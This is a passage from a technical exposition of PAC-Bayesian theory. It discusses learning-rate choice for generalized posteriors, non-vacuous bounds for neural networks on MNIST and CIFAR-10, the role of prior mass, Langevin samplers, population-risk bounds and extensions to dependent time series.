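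Where the test fails, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the posterior as a randomised decision rule and the prior as a default rule. They warn against treating the normalising integral as evidence for a model. Adding a data-dependent constant to the loss leaves the posterior unchanged but rescales the integral, so two analysts with identical posteriors could report different evidence. This objection does not affect comparisons of PAC-Bayes bounds if both models use the same loss, because the constant shifts both bounds equally.

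### The dispute over the learning rate

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood fixes ω at 1. For a general loss, the analyst has to choose ω. Bissiri and colleagues describe several options without endorsing one. Their "unit information" approach sets ω so that the expected loss on one observation, multiplied by ω, equals the prior's expected loss. For estimating the mean of a population with variance σ², using squared loss and a Gaussian prior, this gives ω = 1/(2σ²), which turns the squared loss into a Gaussian log-likelihood.

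Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, argue that even with a likelihood, ω = 1 can be a bad choice when the model is wrong. In their simplest experiment, a fair coin is flipped for each observation. On heads, x is uniform on [−1, 1] and y is noise around zero, and on tails both are exactly zero. The learner averages over polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere. The best prediction, y = 0, is in the model, yet the standard posterior overfits with 100 observations. In their main experiments, the posterior moves towards increasingly complex models as the sample grows. The easy observations at zero cause the problem, since standard Bayes performs well without them.

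Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, tries a grid of learning rates from 1 downwards. For each ω, it computes the posterior from the first i − 1 observations, records the average loss of that posterior's predictors on observation i, and adds up these losses over the sample. It then selects the ω with the smallest total. In the polynomial example, this ω was about 0.4. Choosing ω by marginal likelihood tends to give a value near 1 and does not help. The marginal likelihood measures the fit of the averaged predictive distribution, which can be good even when the individual predictors fit badly. SafeBayes instead uses the expected loss of a predictor drawn at random from the posterior, as PAC-Bayes bounds on ∫R dρ do. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data cause such failures.

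*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) finds that ω matters for prediction in small samples but has no meaningful effect in moderate or large ones. This is compatible with the SafeBayes results, because the paper studies samples large enough for the posterior to concentrate, whereas SafeBayes selects a small ω only when the standard posterior fails to do so. Once the posterior has concentrated, predictions hardly change with ω, so the data contain little information about which value predicts best. This may explain why the ω selected by cross-validation can tend to zero or jump to infinity, a behaviour analysed in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026). Posterior predictive checks, which compare the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model, can also fail to identify ω. *When can a posterior predictive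 check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports exact degeneracy in Gaussian models. With a flat prior and known noise variance, for example, the posterior mean is the least-squares fit at every ω, so the check gives the same result for all of them.

Other statisticians choose ω so that a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in 95% of samples. For a single quantity of interest, Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, does this by matching the posterior variance to the sampling variance of the estimate. In large samples the posterior variance is about A/(nω), where A depends on the curvature of the population risk, and the sampling variance is about B/n, so the two match at ω = A/B. For a population mean under squared loss this is again 1/(2σ²), but in a model with several parameters A/B can differ between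 quantities, so one ω may not calibrate them all. Tanaka's method estimates the ratio from one preliminary posterior and needs two fits, while a bootstrap method with the same aim needed a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 fits in Tanaka's experiments.

A learner who wants the smallest certificate may choose a very different ω. In the running example, β = 890 corresponds to ω = 0.089. Under the 0-1 loss, this is the posterior of a Bayesian who thinks that noise flips 48% of the labels. A Bayesian who expected an error rate of 10% would use ω = log 9 ≈ 2.20, which is about 25 times larger. The small value reflects the worst-case variance in Hoeffding's inequality more than it reflects the data. Alquier warns that a poor β does more harm to a Gibbs posterior than to empirical risk minimisation, where β affects only the bound. For a Gibbs posterior, β also changes the predictions, and a β that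 minimises a loose bound will probably perform badly in practice.

### How far the optimality extends

The Gibbs posterior minimises an upper bound on the average risk, so another posterior may have a lower average risk. The result assumes a fixed β. It also holds for Catoni's 2007 bound, as Bokov and colleagues prove, because that bound is an increasing function of the same objective.

McAllester's square-root bound and the Seeger–Maurer bound both increase with the average empirical risk and with the divergence, though they combine them differently. Among all posteriors with a given average empirical risk between the lowest empirical risk and the prior average, the Gibbs posterior with that average has the smallest divergence. The minimisers of these bounds are therefore also Gibbs posteriors, or limits of them, but at a β that depends on the sample. That β can be hard to find, and Alquier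 notes that a joint search over β and ρ may get stuck in local minima.

Using a different divergence in the bound can change the shape of the minimiser. Alquier gives a bound that uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density dρ/dφ under the prior. If we replace KL by this divergence in the objective, the optimal density decreases linearly with the empirical risk and is zero beyond a cut-off. For the three predictors at β = 50, the weights become 0.583, 0.417 and 0.

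In practice, drawing exact samples from Π_n is very difficult in high dimensions, so learners often use the best distribution ρ in a simpler family, such as Gaussians with independent coordinates. This is called a variational approximation. The linear bound still holds for ρ, but by the identity at the start of the section, it is larger than the bound for Π_n by exactly KL(ρ‖Π_n)/β. Minimising the bound within the family therefore also finds the member closest to Π_n in this divergence.

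Even when computed exactly, the minimum −(1/β) log ∫exp(−βR_n) dφ depends on the sample, because R_n is in the exponent. A second sample of 10,000 e-mails would give different empirical risks and hence a different minimum, even with the same prior and β. The bound therefore gives a certificate for the observed sample but not a convergence rate.

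## Certificates computed for neural networks

In the Gaussian example with 10,000 observations, the linear bound became vacuous, meaning it exceeded 1, once the model had about 8,700 parameters. Image classifiers often have hundreds of thousands or millions of parameters, and for a long time PAC-Bayes bounds for them were vacuous. John Langford and Rich Caruana had obtained useful bounds only for networks with two hidden units.

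### Gaussian posteriors on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended the approach to networks with millions of parameters, trained on tens of thousands of examples. They placed a Gaussian distribution on the weights and optimised the PAC-Bayes bound directly, so the posterior could stay wide in directions where the loss is flat. On a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits, their bounds were between 0.16 and 0.22, with test errors near 0.03.

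María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained much smaller values in 2021, also with Gaussian posteriors. Their results on the full ten-class MNIST task depend heavily on the prior.

| Network | Prior | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Fixed in advance | 0.3155 | 0.0921 |
| Fully connected | Trained on half the data | 0.0279 | 0.0202 |
| Convolutional | Fixed in advance | 0.2165 | 0.0513 |
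| Convolutional | Trained on half the data | 0.0155 | 0.0104 |

Neither group used a Gibbs posterior, so the choice of a Gaussian accounts for some of the looseness.

### Training the prior on part of the data

A prior may depend on data as long as the empirical risk in the bound is computed on other data. The learner splits the sample in two, trains a network on the first part and centres a Gaussian prior on the trained weights. Given the first part, this prior is fixed, so the proof applies to the second part. In the bound, n is then the size of the second part and the empirical risk is the average loss on it. The posterior can still depend on all the data.

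Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, argue that a small bound then depends mostly on the prior. The network trained on the first part must already predict the second part well for the bound to be small. The prior usually also has a small variance, which keeps the posterior close to it. A learner could skip the posterior, use the second part as a test set and apply a concentration inequality to the errors on it. In 13 of the 14 published cases they examined, this test bound was smaller than the PAC-Bayes bound. For the fully connected MNIST network it was 0.0224, compared with 0.0279.

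The term log(2√n) puts the Seeger–Maurer bound at a disadvantage in this comparison even if the posterior equals the prior. With zero divergence, 30,000 examples, an error rate of 0.0202 and δ = 0.035, the bound is 0.0239. Its advantage is that sample splitting lets the final predictor learn from every example, whereas a test set leaves fewer examples for training. But if the posterior hardly differs from the prior, it has learned little from the second part of the sample.

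The best counterexample predates the criticism: in 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight bounds for deep networks using a prior that favoured compressible networks and used no training data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept the result but attribute it to the idea of compression. In their view, PAC-Bayes theory turns an insight about which networks generalise into a numerical bound, but the insight has to come from elsewhere.

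### What the prior must already contain

Their more general argument applies to any prior, and they introduce it with two predictors. Let n = 500 and δ = 0.05, and let one predictor make no errors on the sample while the other errs half the time. A uniform prior has an average empirical risk of 0.25, and at β = 100 its Gibbs posterior has a linear bound of 0.062. A prior that puts all its weight on a single predictor with empirical risk 0.10 has a lower average risk but a higher bound, 0.155, because the posterior must equal the prior.

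The terms βC²/(8n) and log(1/δ)/β together add 0.055 to each bound. The uniform prior adds only log(2)/β ≈ 0.007 for discarding the bad predictor, while the concentrated prior adds its full empirical risk of 0.10. The uniform prior gives the better bound despite its higher average empirical risk because it puts half its weight on a perfect predictor.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most known PAC-Bayes bounds, the smallest attainable value depends only on the distribution of R_n(θ) when θ is drawn from the prior. These include McAllester's bound, the Seeger–Maurer bound and the linear bound. The proof averages any posterior's density over all predictors that have the same empirical risk. This leaves the average empirical risk unchanged and, by Jensen's inequality, cannot increase the divergence. The architecture and the number of parameters therefore affect the best bound only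 through the distribution of empirical risk under the prior. If that distribution is the same for random labels as for true ones, the best bound is the same too, even though nobody can predict random labels.

They also calculate that certifying a risk of G with the linear bound requires a prior mass of roughly exp(−2nG²)/δ on predictors with low empirical risk. For 60,000 examples, G = 0.015 and δ = 0.035, the required mass is 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹. In their numerical evaluation, this mass is on predictors with a training error below 1%.

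Whether that is a lot depends on how much information about the task the prior encodes. If predictors drawn from the prior separate the ten digits perfectly but assign the ten labels in random order, a draw is a perfect predictor with probability 1/10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. If they instead find twenty pure clusters, two per digit, and label each cluster independently at random, the probability drops to 10⁻²⁰, which is too small. Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider even this second prior very optimistic, and doubt that deep learning has a natural prior that meets the requirement. For instance, in very wide networks with many layers, suitably scaled Gaussian weights give outputs that hardly respond to the input.

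The threshold of 10⁻¹¹ is specific to the linear bound, however. Under the twenty-cluster prior, a posterior concentrated on the perfect predictor has a divergence of 46, and the Seeger–Maurer bound is 0.0009. Certifying 0.015 with that bound requires a prior mass of only about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on predictors without training errors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect tighter bounds to require less of the prior, but do not calculate how much less. Their theorem about the distribution of empirical risks holds whichever bound is used.

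### Prior volume and a single draw

Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, arrives at the same quantity from the other direction. He bounds the risk of a single predictor drawn from the Gibbs posterior. For a loss in [0,1] and n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

kl(R_n(θ)‖R(θ)) ≤ [Λ(θ) + log(2√n/δ)]/n,

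where

Λ(θ) = inf over r of { βr + log(1/φ(R_n ≤ R_n(θ) + r)) }.

The probability inside the logarithm is the prior mass of all predictors whose empirical risk exceeds that of the drawn predictor by at most r. To derive the bound, we apply Markov's inequality to the sample and the draw jointly, which leaves the log density of the Gibbs posterior at θ as the complexity term:

−βR_n(θ) − log ∫exp(−βR_n) dφ.

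This is at most βr + log(1/φ(R_n ≤ R_n(θ) + r)), by the earlier prior-mass bound on the log-integral applied at the risk level R_n(θ) + r, and we can choose r to minimize this bound.

Setting r = 1 makes the logarithm zero and gives Λ(θ) ≤ β. This recovers older bounds of order β/n, which hold for any data and become vacuous when β exceeds n. When β is large (low temperature), r has to be small, and the bound depends on how much prior mass lies near the minimum loss. If the empirical risk minimisers have positive prior mass p, then r = 0 gives Λ(θ) ≤ log(1/p) at every β, including in the zero-temperature limit.

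The relevant prior mass is a total over the whole parameter space, so a predictor drawn from a narrow minimum has the same bound as one drawn from a wide minimum with equal empirical risk. Wide minima improve the bound for both because they contribute most of the mass. Measuring prior mass also answers a well-known objection to explaining generalisation by flat minima, that a change of coordinates can make a flat minimum sharp without changing the predictor. The same change transforms the prior, so the prior mass of the region stays the same.

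Maurer roughly estimates the prior mass required for a dataset like MNIST with 10,000 examples, a test error of 0.01 and β = 100,000. The prior must put a mass of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, on predictors with training error below 0.001. He finds this requirement reassuringly modest. But nobody could measure such a small mass by drawing networks from the prior and counting those with training error below 0.001, and he concedes that the bound "seems incomputable".

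### Low temperatures from high ones

The temperature identity gives a way to compute the divergence without counting. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, insert it into the Seeger–Maurer bound. If m(b) is the mean training loss at inverse temperature b, then KL(Π_n‖φ) is the area between the graph of m from b = 0 to b = β and the horizontal line at height m(β). A bound at β = 64,000 therefore requires the mean losses at all smaller b, where the posterior is noisier.

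In practice, the learner runs a sampler at a few inverse temperatures b, multiplies the mean loss at each by the gap to the next b, and adds up the products. Since m(b) never increases with b, using the value at the start of each interval can only overestimate the integral, which may loosen the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

At low temperatures, a large network fits true and random labels alike, so its training error is a poor predictor of its test error. At higher temperatures, the training errors for true and random labels differ. In an experiment with 8,000 MNIST images and true labels, the mean training error fell from 0.5 at b = 0 to 0.17 at b = 500 and 0.10 at b = 1,000. If we treat these error rates as the loss, the first two intervals add 250 + 85 = 335 to the sum. A curve that stayed at 0.5 would add 500, and would also add more than the true-label curve in the later, wider intervals.

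The curve m(b) depends on the data only through the distribution of R_n under the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reduce the bound to this same distribution. When m(b) falls faster for true labels than for random ones, the prior, here a plain Gaussian on the weights, already gives more mass to networks that fit the true labels than to networks that fit the random ones.

### What the sampler has to achieve

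Maurer and colleagues approximate the Gibbs posterior with Langevin algorithms, which add noise to gradient descent. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ and step size η, each step is

θ ← θ − η[∇R_n(θ) + θ/(βσ²)] + √(2η/β) ξ,

where ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables. To save computation, most of the experiments estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

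If the sampler's distribution is ν instead of Π_n, imperfect convergence adds KL(ν‖Π_n) to the complexity term, just as a variational approximation does. For an idealised sampler that leaves Π_n unchanged and starts from the prior, KL(ν‖Π_n) never increases during training. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, by Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, uses this fact to bound the gap between training and test error at any time by a term of order √(β/n). This bound is the same for random labels and is vacuous for β > n. Maurer and colleagues improve it by taking convergence into account. They bound KL(ν‖φ) by a weighted average of βm(0), which is essentially the earlier value, and the integral of m(b). The weight on βm(0) is the ratio of KL(ν‖Π_n) to its initial value, KL(φ‖Π_n), so it shrinks to zero as the sampler converges.

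The available convergence theorems are of little use for real networks. They require a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition on the target distribution that makes Langevin dynamics converge exponentially fast. Even with favourable values for the unknown constants, the smallest network, which has 392,500 parameters, would need a step size of around 10⁻⁷, whereas the experiments used 0.005 and 0.01. Maurer and colleagues knew of no sufficient test for convergence, so they ran each sampler for at least 4,000 steps and stopped when a slow running average of the loss no longer fell.

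To compensate, they calibrate the area with random labels. With two classes, any network's true error on random labels is 1/2. They train the same network on randomly labelled copies of the images, compute the area, and find the smallest factor by which they must multiply it to keep the bound at or above 1/2 at every temperature. They then multiply the area for the true labels by the same factor. This assumes that sampling errors distort both areas in the same proportion and that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight for random labels. If the bound is loose, the real divergence could be larger than the calibrated one. They sketch an argument for the proportionality in Bayesian linear regression at low temperature, but have no proof for neural networks.

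All the calibration factors were below 1, so calibration lowered every bound. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers, the factor was 0.77 on MNIST and 0.89 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, it was 0.08, which cuts the area by more than 90%. In the two-layer experiments, the factor varied by about 0.02 over ten random seeds, so a lucky seed does not explain those factors, but this consistency does not test the assumption of equal distortion.

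### True labels, random labels and the resulting numbers

The main experiments use 8,000 training images for binary classification of digits 0–4 against 5–9 on MNIST and animals against vehicles on CIFAR-10. The two-layer MNIST network has about 1.8 million parameters, more than 200 per training image. The sampler uses a bounded cross-entropy loss, while the bounds are on the 0-1 error, with δ = 0.01. All bounds in the table are calibrated.

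| Data | Network | Bound, β = 1,000 | Bound, β = 64,000 | Test error, β = 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 hidden layers of 1,000 units | 0.1766 | 0.0860 | 0.0498 |
| MNIST | 3 hidden layers of 500 units | 0.2347 | 0.1314 | 0.0549 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 0.0887 | 0.0375 | 0.0317 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 hidden layers of 1,500 units | 0.2905 | 0.2266 | 0.1719 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 hidden layers of 1,000 units | 0.3635 | 0.2807 | 0.1782 |
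| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.2330 | 0.2030 | 0.0903 |

At β = 64,000, eight times the sample size, every bound exceeds the test error by a factor of at most 2.4. Bounds of order β/n would be vacuous here. On both datasets, the bounds at β = 1,000 rank the three networks in the same order as their test errors at low temperatures, so a learner could use them to choose an architecture before running the sampler at those temperatures.

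With random labels, the two-layer networks reached a training error of about 0.1 or less at β = 64,000, which confirms that they can memorise noise. The bound stayed above 0.5, but this is not independent evidence for the method, because the calibration factor was chosen to keep it there. Comparing the bound with the test errors for true labels does test the method, because those errors were not used in the calibration.

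Maurer and colleagues also trained on the full ten-class MNIST data and compared their results with those of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for priors fixed in advance. For the fully connected network, their bound was 0.2470 and their test error 0.0338, against 0.3155 and 0.0921 for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. For the convolutional network, the figures were 0.2025 and 0.0182, against 0.2165 and 0.0513. The newer networks predict much better, partly because they did not have to be trained to minimise a bound. But their bounds are about seven and eleven times the test error, far looser than in the two-class experiments. They also depend on the calibration, whereas the older bounds hold with a proven probability.

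## Replacing empirical risk by population risk when losses are bounded

Every certificate so far depends on the observed sample. To find how fast the risk of a Gibbs posterior falls as n grows, we need a right-hand side that is the same for every sample. For a loss in [0,C], replacing R_n by R loosens the bound very little if we only want to bound the average over samples. It loosens a high-probability bound more, by an amount that depends on the proof.

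### The bound in expectation

Before it reaches Markov's inequality, the proof of the linear bound shows that

E exp( sup over ρ of { β∫(R − R_n) dρ − KL(ρ‖φ) } − β²C²/(8n) ) ≤ 1.

By Jensen's inequality, the mean of the exponent is then at most zero. For the Gibbs posterior this gives

E∫R dΠ_n ≤ E[ ∫R_n dΠ_n + KL(Π_n‖φ)/β ] + βC²/(8n).

On every sample, the quantity in square brackets is the minimum of ∫R_n dρ + KL(ρ‖φ)/β over all ρ. The mean of a minimum is at most the minimum of the means, because the minimum never exceeds the value at any fixed ρ. If ρ does not depend on the sample, the mean of ∫R_n dρ is ∫R dρ. As Alquier shows, population risk therefore appears without any further concentration inequality:

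E∫R dΠ_n ≤ inf over ρ of { ∫R dρ + KL(ρ‖φ)/β } + βC²/(8n).

In the running example, with M = 1,000 predictors, a uniform prior and n = 10,000, we can take ρ to be the point mass on the best predictor θ*. The bound is tightest at β = √(8n log M) ≈ 743, where the expected risk of the Gibbs posterior is at most R(θ*) + 0.0186.

The infimum has the same form as the minimum that defines Π_n, with R in place of R_n. Let Z(β) = ∫exp(−βR) dφ be the population integral. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the infimum equals −(1/β) log Z(β) and is attained by the population Gibbs measure φ_β, which has density exp(−βR)/Z(β) with respect to the prior. A learner who knew the population risk would use φ_β instead of Π_n. The temperature identity also holds for R, so −(1/β) log Z(β) is the average of ∫R dφ_b over inverse temperatures b from 0 to β.

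Catoni gave this argument in his 2007 monograph for the 0-1 loss, with the exact moment of a coin flip instead of Hoeffding's inequality:

E∫R dΠ_n ≤ (β/n)/(1 − exp(−β/n)) · [ −(1/β) log Z(β) ].

If the best of the 1,000 predictors has risk 0.10, this bound is 0.1122 at β = 1,175, compared with 0.1186 from the linear version at its own best β. The bound also implies that if β grows without limit while β/n tends to zero, the expected risk of the Gibbs posterior approaches the lowest risk attainable under the prior.

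Using a posterior ρ other than Π_n increases the linear bound by E KL(ρ‖Π_n)/β. For example, if the learner discards the predictors with the highest empirical risk until half of the Gibbs weight remains, the truncated posterior has divergence log 2 from Π_n, which adds 0.0009 to the bound at β = 743.

The thousand coin-flipping predictors show how much exchanging the mean and the minimum can loosen the bound. All of them have risk 0.5, so every posterior has risk 0.5 and −(1/β) log Z(β) is also 0.5. At β = 200, the empirical minimum averages about 0.4975, because the Gibbs posterior puts more weight on predictors that happened to do well on the sample. Adding βC²/(8n) = 0.0025 brings the bound with empirical risk to 0.5, which equals the true risk. The bound with population risk is 0.5025. The exchange therefore loosens the bound by as much as the Hoeffding term does in this example, and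 that term halves if n doubles at the same β.

### Why the exchange fails on a single sample

The argument compares averages over samples, and Catoni warns that one random quantity can have a smaller mean than another and still exceed it with large probability. If Θ contains a single predictor θ with risk 0.10, the minimum is R_n(θ). Under the 0-1 loss with 10,000 examples, R_n(θ) has mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.003, and it exceeds 0.10 on almost half of all samples. The proportion can be much higher. If the predictor's risk is 0.99999 instead, its empirical risk is 1 on about 90% of samples.

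Adding more predictors may not help, because a sample with many ambiguous e-mails raises the empirical risk of every spam filter, and so raises the minimum. A bound that holds with high probability must therefore allow for samples on which R_n is too high. Using Markov's inequality to turn the bound in expectation into a high-probability bound would multiply the margin by 20 at δ = 0.05, from 0.0186 to 0.37.

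### The reverse inequality

Hoeffding's inequality treats both directions alike. If we apply it to R_n(θ) − R(θ) instead of R(θ) − R_n(θ), the four-step proof of the linear bound goes through unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

∫R_n dρ ≤ ∫R dρ + βC²/(8n) + [KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ)]/β.

Alquier combines this reverse inequality with the forward one. Each fails with probability at most δ/2 if we replace log(1/δ) by log(2/δ), so by the union bound both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. On such a sample, the forward inequality bounds ∫R dΠ_n by the minimum of the empirical objective, and the reverse inequality then replaces ∫R_n dρ inside that minimum. The result is

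∫R dΠ_n ≤ inf over ρ of { ∫R dρ + βC²/(4n) + 2[KL(ρ‖φ) + log(2/δ)]/β }.

Every term except the risk is twice as large as in the forward inequality. For the 1,000 predictors and δ = 0.05, the best β is 921 and the margin above R(θ*) is 0.0460.

Doubling the divergence also changes the optimal ρ. The infimum of ∫R dρ + 2KL(ρ‖φ)/β is −(2/β) log Z(β/2), attained at φ_{β/2}. This infimum equals the average of ∫R dφ_b over b from 0 to β/2. Since ∫R dφ_b never increases with b, this average is at least as large as the average over the full range from 0 to β.

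### A comparison fixed before the data

The second KL term comes from making the reverse inequality hold for every ρ simultaneously, which the proof does not need. The forward inequality must hold for every ρ because Π_n depends on the sample, but the reverse step uses ρ only as a comparison, so we can fix it in advance.

For one fixed ρ, Jensen's inequality and then Hoeffding's inequality for each θ give

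E exp(β∫(R_n − R) dρ) ≤ ∫E exp(β[R_n − R]) dρ ≤ exp(β²C²/(8n)).

There is no supremum over ρ and hence no change of measure. Markov's inequality now shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

∫R_n dρ ≤ ∫R dρ + βC²/(8n) + log(2/δ)/β.

The forward inequality, also with failure probability δ/2, bounds ∫R dΠ_n by the empirical objective at this same ρ. Adding the two gives

∫R dΠ_n ≤ ∫R dρ + βC²/(4n) + [KL(ρ‖φ) + 2 log(2/δ)]/β.

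The best fixed choice is the ρ that minimises ∫R dρ + KL(ρ‖φ)/β, which is the population Gibbs measure φ_β. We cannot compute it, but it does not depend on the sample, and the proof requires nothing else. With probability at least 1 − δ,

∫R dΠ_n ≤ −(1/β) log Z(β) + βC²/(4n) + 2 log(2/δ)/β.

Fixing ρ does not restrict the final result, because the previous bound is smallest at φ_β. If the bound holds at φ_β, it holds for every other ρ on the same sample.

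In the running example, the margin falls from 0.0460 to 0.0378 at β = 756. The reduction grows with the divergence. When KL(ρ‖φ) is much larger than log(2/δ), as with many continuous parameters, optimising β reduces the margin by a factor of about √2.

Catoni used the same step in 2007 for a different purpose, in proving high-probability bounds with a prior that depends on the population risk. He bounds an infimum over all distributions by its value at one fixed population Gibbs measure, and no extra divergence appears. His population-risk bounds for a fixed prior hold in expectation. He works with a transformed risk and exact Bernoulli moments, whereas the derivation above uses Hoeffding's inequality.

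He also avoids the union bound. Let A be the exponent in the forward inequality and B the exponent in the reverse one, so that E exp(A) and E exp(B) are both at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E exp((A + B)/2) ≤ √(E exp(A) · E exp(B)) ≤ 1.

Applying Markov's inequality once then gives A + B ≤ 2 log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. This replaces 2 log(2/δ) with 2 log(1/δ) and lowers the margin to 0.0359.

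The bound also tightens slightly if the reverse step uses a different exponent. The forward inequality must use the β that defines Π_n, but the fixed comparison need not. With its own best exponent, the reverse step adds C√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), or 0.0136. The total is then 0.0366, exactly the margin of the empirical risk minimiser in the earlier calculation for finite Θ. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz to unequal weights, combines both improvements.

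| Proof for the finite example | Best β | Margin above R(θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse inequality for every ρ, union bound | 921 | 0.0460 |
| Fixed comparison, union bound | 756 | 0.0378 |
| Fixed comparison, union bound, separate exponents | 921 | 0.0366 |
| Fixed comparison, Cauchy–Schwarz | 718 | 0.0359 |
| Fixed comparison, Hölder, separate exponents | 890 | 0.0345 |
| In expectation only | 743 | 0.0186 |

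The rows concern slightly different posteriors, because β is part of the definition of Π_n.

### A lower bound on the risk

The fixed comparison also improves the reverse inequality for the Gibbs posterior itself, even though Π_n depends on the data. Recall that F_n(β) = −log ∫exp(−βR_n) dφ is β times the minimum of the empirical objective. Evaluating that objective at φ_β shows, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

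F_n(β) ≤ −log Z(β) + β²C²/(8n) + log(1/δ).

By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, −log Z(β) is at most β∫R dρ + KL(ρ‖φ) for every ρ, so we may now insert ρ = Π_n. The left-hand side equals β∫R_n dΠ_n + KL(Π_n‖φ). The two divergences cancel, leaving

∫R dΠ_n ≥ ∫R_n dΠ_n − βC²/(8n) − log(1/δ)/β.

Catoni proves a sharper version for the 0-1 loss. For any other posterior ρ, his bound includes KL(ρ‖Π_n) instead of KL(ρ‖φ).

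A learner can compute this lower bound. In the running example at β = 890, suppose the Gibbs posterior puts nearly all its weight on one predictor with empirical risk 0.10. The forward inequality gives an upper bound of 0.122 on its population risk, and the new inequality gives a lower bound of 0.0855. Each bound holds with probability at least 0.95. The original reverse inequality, with its divergence of log 1,000, would have given a lower bound of only 0.078.

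Taking expectations instead of using Markov's inequality gives a simpler result, E∫R_n dΠ_n ≤ E∫R dΠ_n for every β. The training error of a Gibbs posterior is therefore at most its population risk when both are averaged over samples.

### What the learner can no longer compute

The population-risk bound gives no certificate because R is unknown. In the running example, it guarantees only that the average risk of the Gibbs posterior at β = 756 is within 0.0378 of the best predictor's risk, which may be high.

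In return, for a finite Θ we can calculate the margin before collecting any data. In the running example, reducing it to 0.01 requires about 143,000 observations with the fixed-comparison bound (with the union bound) and about 212,000 with the bound with the doubled divergence. We can't plan this way with the empirical minimum, because we know it only after training.

For continuous parameters, even the margin depends on unknown quantities. Z(β) depends on how much prior mass lies on predictors with nearly minimal risk, so a rate requires assumptions about both R and the prior. The derivation also relies on Hoeffding's inequality in both directions. For unbounded losses, Wang and Yang replace R_n by R in a similar way under a two-sided moment condition.

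### Learning from one dependent time series

The derivation requires exponential moment bounds for R − R_n and R_n − R, which can hold even when the examples are not independent. Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth (2026) prove such bounds in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* for models that engineers use to predict and control physical systems. Each predictor has an internal state, a vector that summarises past measurements. At every time step, it updates this state by a fixed linear rule and uses it to predict the output. The learner has a single time series of length n, generated by a linear system of the same general kind driven by random noise.

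Hoeffding's inequality for independent examples no longer applies, because prediction errors at neighbouring times depend on each other. The mean of R_n(θ) also no longer equals R(θ). The population risk R(θ) is the long-run error of a predictor that has processed an infinite past, but the learner has to start each predictor from a zero state at the first observation.

Petreczky and colleagues therefore introduce an intermediate empirical risk, which uses predictions based on the infinite past. Its mean is R(θ), and a concentration inequality for weakly dependent processes bounds its deviation from R(θ). A separate calculation bounds the difference between the intermediate risk and R_n(θ). Both steps require stable systems, in which the influence of old inputs decays geometrically.

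The constants depend strongly on how fast the system's response to past noise decays. One of them is the sum over k of k times the size of the response to noise from k steps ago. If that response is a^k, the sum is a/(1 − a)², which equals 2 for a = 0.5, 90 for a = 0.9 and 9,900 for a = 0.99.

With these moment bounds, they prove a forward and a reverse inequality, each of which holds for all posteriors simultaneously. They take β proportional to √n, divided by a power of log n when the noise is unbounded. For Gibbs posteriors, they bound the excess risk of a single model chosen in one of three ways: a random draw from Π_n, the mean of the parameters under Π_n, or the parameter with the highest posterior density. The prior must be Gaussian or uniform on a ball, and the system's response must change smoothly enough with the parameters. For the posterior mean, they also assume that the population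 risk is strongly convex.

The rates depend on the noise and the loss. A Lipschitz loss changes by at most a constant times the change in the prediction. The last column gives the excess-risk rate at one million observations, with all constants set to 1.

| Noise and loss | Margin between average risks | Excess risk from Π_n | At n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded noise | 1/√n | (log n)/√n | 0.014 |
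| Unbounded noise, Lipschitz loss | (log n)/√n | (log n)²/√n | 0.19 |
| Unbounded noise, squared loss | (log n)^(3/2)/√n | (log n)^(5/2)/√n | 0.71 |

The first column gives the rates when the divergence is fixed. In the second, the comparison distribution has to concentrate around the best parameter as n grows, so its divergence from the prior grows like log n. For bounded noise, the full factor of log n comes from the choice of β rather than from dependence. With β proportional to √(n log n), the same inequalities would give √(log n/n), as in the Gaussian example with independent data.

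The constant in the excess-risk bound for a random draw and for the posterior mean contains the divergence twice, once for each direction, as in Alquier's theorem. The comparison distribution is centred on the best parameter and does not depend on the data, so the fixed-comparison step should remove one of the two divergence terms here too.

For unbounded noise, the theorem gives a useful rate but not a useful numerical guarantee. One constant is at least exp(196s² + 3s), where s measures the size of the noise, and this exceeds 10⁸⁶ at s = 1. Expressing the data in larger units makes s smaller but also makes the other terms larger relative to the noise.

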